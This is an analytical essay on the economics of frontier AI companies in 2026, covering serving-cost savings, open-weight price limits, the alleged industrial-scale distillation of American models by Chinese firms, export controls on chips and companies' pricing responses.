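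OpenAI hasn't listed its shares yet, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) links to a report that it could be ready to do so in 2027. A company that depends on private investors can sell below cost for as long as they agree to cover the losses, so low prices don't prove that its costs are low.

### Why the leader might pull away

Large companies gain more from the same discovery. A 20% cut in the cost of serving models saves $2 billion a year for a company that spends $10 billion, and $10 million for one that spends $50 million. If the engineers, agents and test hardware needed to find the saving cost $20 million, the large company recovers 100 times that amount in a year, while the small one recovers half.

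These amounts are realistic for the leading companies. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. If half of that went to serving customers, cutting that part by 20% would save about $2.2 billion a year.

The developer of the strongest model can also use it before anyone else can. Its agents might spend three months rewriting kernels and running experiments before a rival can rent them. Whether this produces a lasting advantage depends on how fast AI research is moving. If software efficiency doubles every year, a rival six months behind pays 41% more for the same work. If it doubles every two months, the rival pays eight times as much. As long as the rival stays six months behind, the relative gap in cost widens only if efficiency starts doubling faster.

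Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies list even unlikely risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely the loop is. But it does suggest that Anthropic considers falling behind in automated research a commercial risk as well as a scientific one.

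Leadership has not been very stable so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue only in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by 144%. In the third quarter, Anthropic grew by 47% and OpenAI by almost 50%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus, problems with data retention in its Fable models, and how impressive OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was. If weaker releases can slow a company's growth that much, early access to its own best model has not been enough to protect it.

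### Why savings spread

Rivals can rent the leader's agents. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Anthropic's Claude Code for software work, according to an advisory from US security agencies (see below). Renting costs more than running a model in-house, and rivals can't rent the leader's newest internal models, but an agent that is a few months old can still write a good kernel.

Methods spread as well. OpenAI got its gain of more than 15% in token generation from speculative decoding, a method Leviathan and his co-authors published in 2022. OpenAI then published an outline of what Sol had improved. The outline doesn't include the code, but competitors can use it to see where to look, and agents are good at searching once they have a metric.

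A small company doesn't have to find savings itself. It can rent an open-weight model from a host that serves thousands of customers and has enough traffic to justify the engineering needed to cut costs. The host then has the advantage of size, though it may not train any models of its own.

Woolf observes that programmers can now try a different model by changing a single setting, and concludes that sellers have little protection from competition. This is true of a general assistant reached through a standard interface, but less so of a model that a customer has fine-tuned, tested and built into its products. A joint House investigation of Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that replacing such a model can take months.

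### How open-weight models limit prices

Any company with enough hardware can serve an open-weight model, so competition between hosts keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A closed model can charge more only to the extent that it is better. Suppose an open model costs $0.10 per task and fails 20% of the time, each failure costs the customer $2 of an employee's time, and a closed model fails 10% of the time:

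- total cost of the open model = $0.10 + 20% × $2 = $0.50
- total cost of the closed model = its price + 10% × $2 = its price + $0.20

The closed model's seller can charge up to $0.30 per task, three times the open model's price. If a new version of the open model fails only 12% of the time, its total cost falls to $0.34 and the closed model's seller can charge at most $0.14, less than half as much as before, even though the closed model performs as well as it did.

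The limit is much looser where mistakes are expensive. If each failure costs $200, as it might in legal work, the closed model in the first comparison is worth up to $20.10 a task. Open-weight models therefore hold down prices most in routine work, and frontier developers can still charge a lot where reliability matters.

Customers seem to be making this comparison. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping businesses control their spending.

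Many of the models that set these limits are Chinese. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that by early September Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use on OpenRouter for 19 weeks in a row. Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4-preview came first in the latest week, with 14.7 trillion tokens. Many developers use OpenRouter specifically for open-weight models, so the ranking overstates their share of all AI use.

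The House Homeland Security Committee gathered documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed Cursor. It concluded in its November report that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. The committee wants less use of Chinese models, but it agrees with the companies that use them about their commercial advantages.

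The committee doubts that the low prices will last. It found that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A developer can release a better version under a stricter licence or keep it closed, but it can't take back files that customers have already downloaded. The old version would continue to limit prices, though less as closed models improved.

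### Copying a model through its public interface

A rival can copy skills from a closed model with the written-answer form of distillation described earlier. It would typically:

1. write or generate many prompts for the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs;
2. send them to the stronger model and store the answers, along with any visible reasoning;
3. discard bad answers, by running the code or having another model grade the text;
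4. train its own model on the rest.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives several examples of Chinese researchers using OpenAI's models to train others. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several agents should divide up programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

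A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appealed to developers short of computing power because they could reuse the result of one expensive query. The answers are also cheap to buy. Ten billion output tokens at Claude Fable 5's rate of $50 per million would cost $500,000, and the customer might later take far more than that in sales from the seller.

Ten billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. That can improve particular skills in post-training, where a few hundred thousand good examples make a large difference, but it can't replace pre-training, so the follower still has to build or obtain a capable base model.

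OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without its permission. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal. A company that breaks the terms may lose its account or be sued for breach of contract, but suing a company in another country is slow, and the company already has the models' output in its training data.

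### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was likely aware.

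According to the agencies, the Chinese companies hid their activity by spreading requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. A fixed monthly fee can make heavy use much cheaper than paying per token, so they may have paid well below list price.

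The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. But even at Fable 5's high rate, buying ten billion tokens would have added less than a tenth to that total. The larger omission is the research that DeepSeek would have had to pay for if nobody else had done it first.

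Part of the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake doesn't disprove the broader charge, but the agencies published no evidence that would let outsiders check the rest of the advisory.

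They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Harvey presented a legal model built on Kimi K3 in August. If the claim is correct, Moonshot trained its own model on data from a rival's newest model within about two months of that model's release.

Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much of China's progress came from distillation.

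### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies. Chen and Li report that it also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this basis. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

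The ministry is right that borrowing goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers, including Cursor and Harvey, building products on Chinese open models. But those models were published for others to use. The six companies are accused of getting around access restrictions and breaking contracts, and a general defence of distillation doesn't address that accusation.

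Accounts differ on how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kimi and DeepSeek models are cheap to serve partly because of their design, which a company can't copy from another model's answers. This supports the second view on cost, but distillation could still be the main reason for gains in some skills.

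The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could neglect original research and come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs. A developer in that position gets close to the leader quickly but has trouble overtaking it.

### How long a lead has to last

Copying costs the leader most when it shortens the period in which customers have no good alternative. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model and earns $400 million of gross profit a month until a rival matches it:

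- break-even lead = $3 billion ÷ $400 million a month = 7.5 months

A twelve-month lead brings in $4.8 billion, which covers the model's $3 billion cost and leaves $1.8 billion for the next one. If the lead lasts only six months, the company brings in $2.4 billion, $600 million less than the model cost.

The company could keep earning money after the rival arrives. At $100 million a month, it would recover the last $600 million in another six months, provided the old model was still worth buying by then. If AI agents cut the cost of developing the model to $2 billion, a five-month lead would be enough to recover it. Automation can therefore help a company recover its costs during a short lead, although it can also shorten that lead.

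Some real leads have lasted less than seven and a half months. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The comparison covers only one skill, and the House Homeland Security Committee, which relays the report, chose it to show how quickly the gap was closing. A lead can also end when the leading company releases a cheaper model of its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra within 75 days at a small fraction of the cost.

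### Chips as a limit on followers

A company that trains its model on the answers of a leading model, a method called distillation, still needs chips for training and experiments. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and the US government announced further restrictions on 16 November. Reuters concluded that distillation could weaken these controls, because developers can get some capabilities from American models instead of from their own experiments.

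Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which avoids importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in November that the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

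In the $3 billion example, that determines whether a company earns back the model's cost during its lead. The comparison is rough, since Moonshot is one of several followers and a company facing the threat of new rules has reason to emphasise the damage. But it shows how a limit on chips could be worth more to American companies than any saving in their own serving costs.

The controls do less to limit the use of Chinese models that already exist. An American hosting company can download Kimi and run it on the newest Nvidia hardware, without any chips in China. A shortage of chips may encourage Chinese developers to publish their models, because other companies then pay for the hardware to run them. Publishing a model brings its developer users but little revenue, unless the licence requires large customers to pay, as some new licences do.

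### What companies have done in response

American companies have mainly responded to cheap rivals by cutting prices. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 in June at a temporary rate of $2 for input and $10 for output. It made that rate permanent in August, eleven days after OpenAI cut the price of Luna. Axios reports that both companies have also adjusted usage limits as agents consume more tokens.

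AI companies' partners are becoming their competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* describes Microsoft openly promoting its own MAI models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest suppliers and received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services in 2025, according to capefearadvisors. If OpenAI wins a customer back from Microsoft, part of what that customer pays may therefore still go to Microsoft.

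OpenAI has looked for other income and began showing ads in ChatGPT in February. In August it put annualized ad revenue at $1 billion, about 2% of the $50 billion annualized revenue it reported for the whole company at the end of September. Its president says most revenue now comes from businesses, the customers Anthropic competes hardest for. Anthropic has started to buy some of its chips instead of renting them all. This could lower its cost per token, but it adds to the fixed costs the company has to recover.

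The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to counter copying by looking for suspicious accounts, sharing what they find with one another, and subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The last measure could harm honest customers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are distilling a model, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 95 copiers and 999 honest customers, so 91% of the accounts that receive worse answers belong to honest customers. Some of them would think the model had got worse and switch to another.

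A developer can also keep its best model private, which prevents competitors from copying it through the public interface and leaves more chips for research. In the earlier example, each month of delaying the release would cost $400 million in gross profit. A company would accept that only if using the model for research was worth more than the lost profit, or if it thought the model was too dangerous to sell, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

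The House committees want the United States to build open-weight models so that companies have a cheap alternative to Chinese ones. Nearly 200 American startups had already asked the government not to cut off access to the Chinese models in the meantime, according to the Chen and Li article. If an American developer spent $3 billion on a model and published the weights, every hosting company could sell access to it from the first day, and the developer would have no head start in which to earn the money back. It would need government support, a licence that charges large users, or another business that benefits when models are cheap, such as selling chips or cloud computing.
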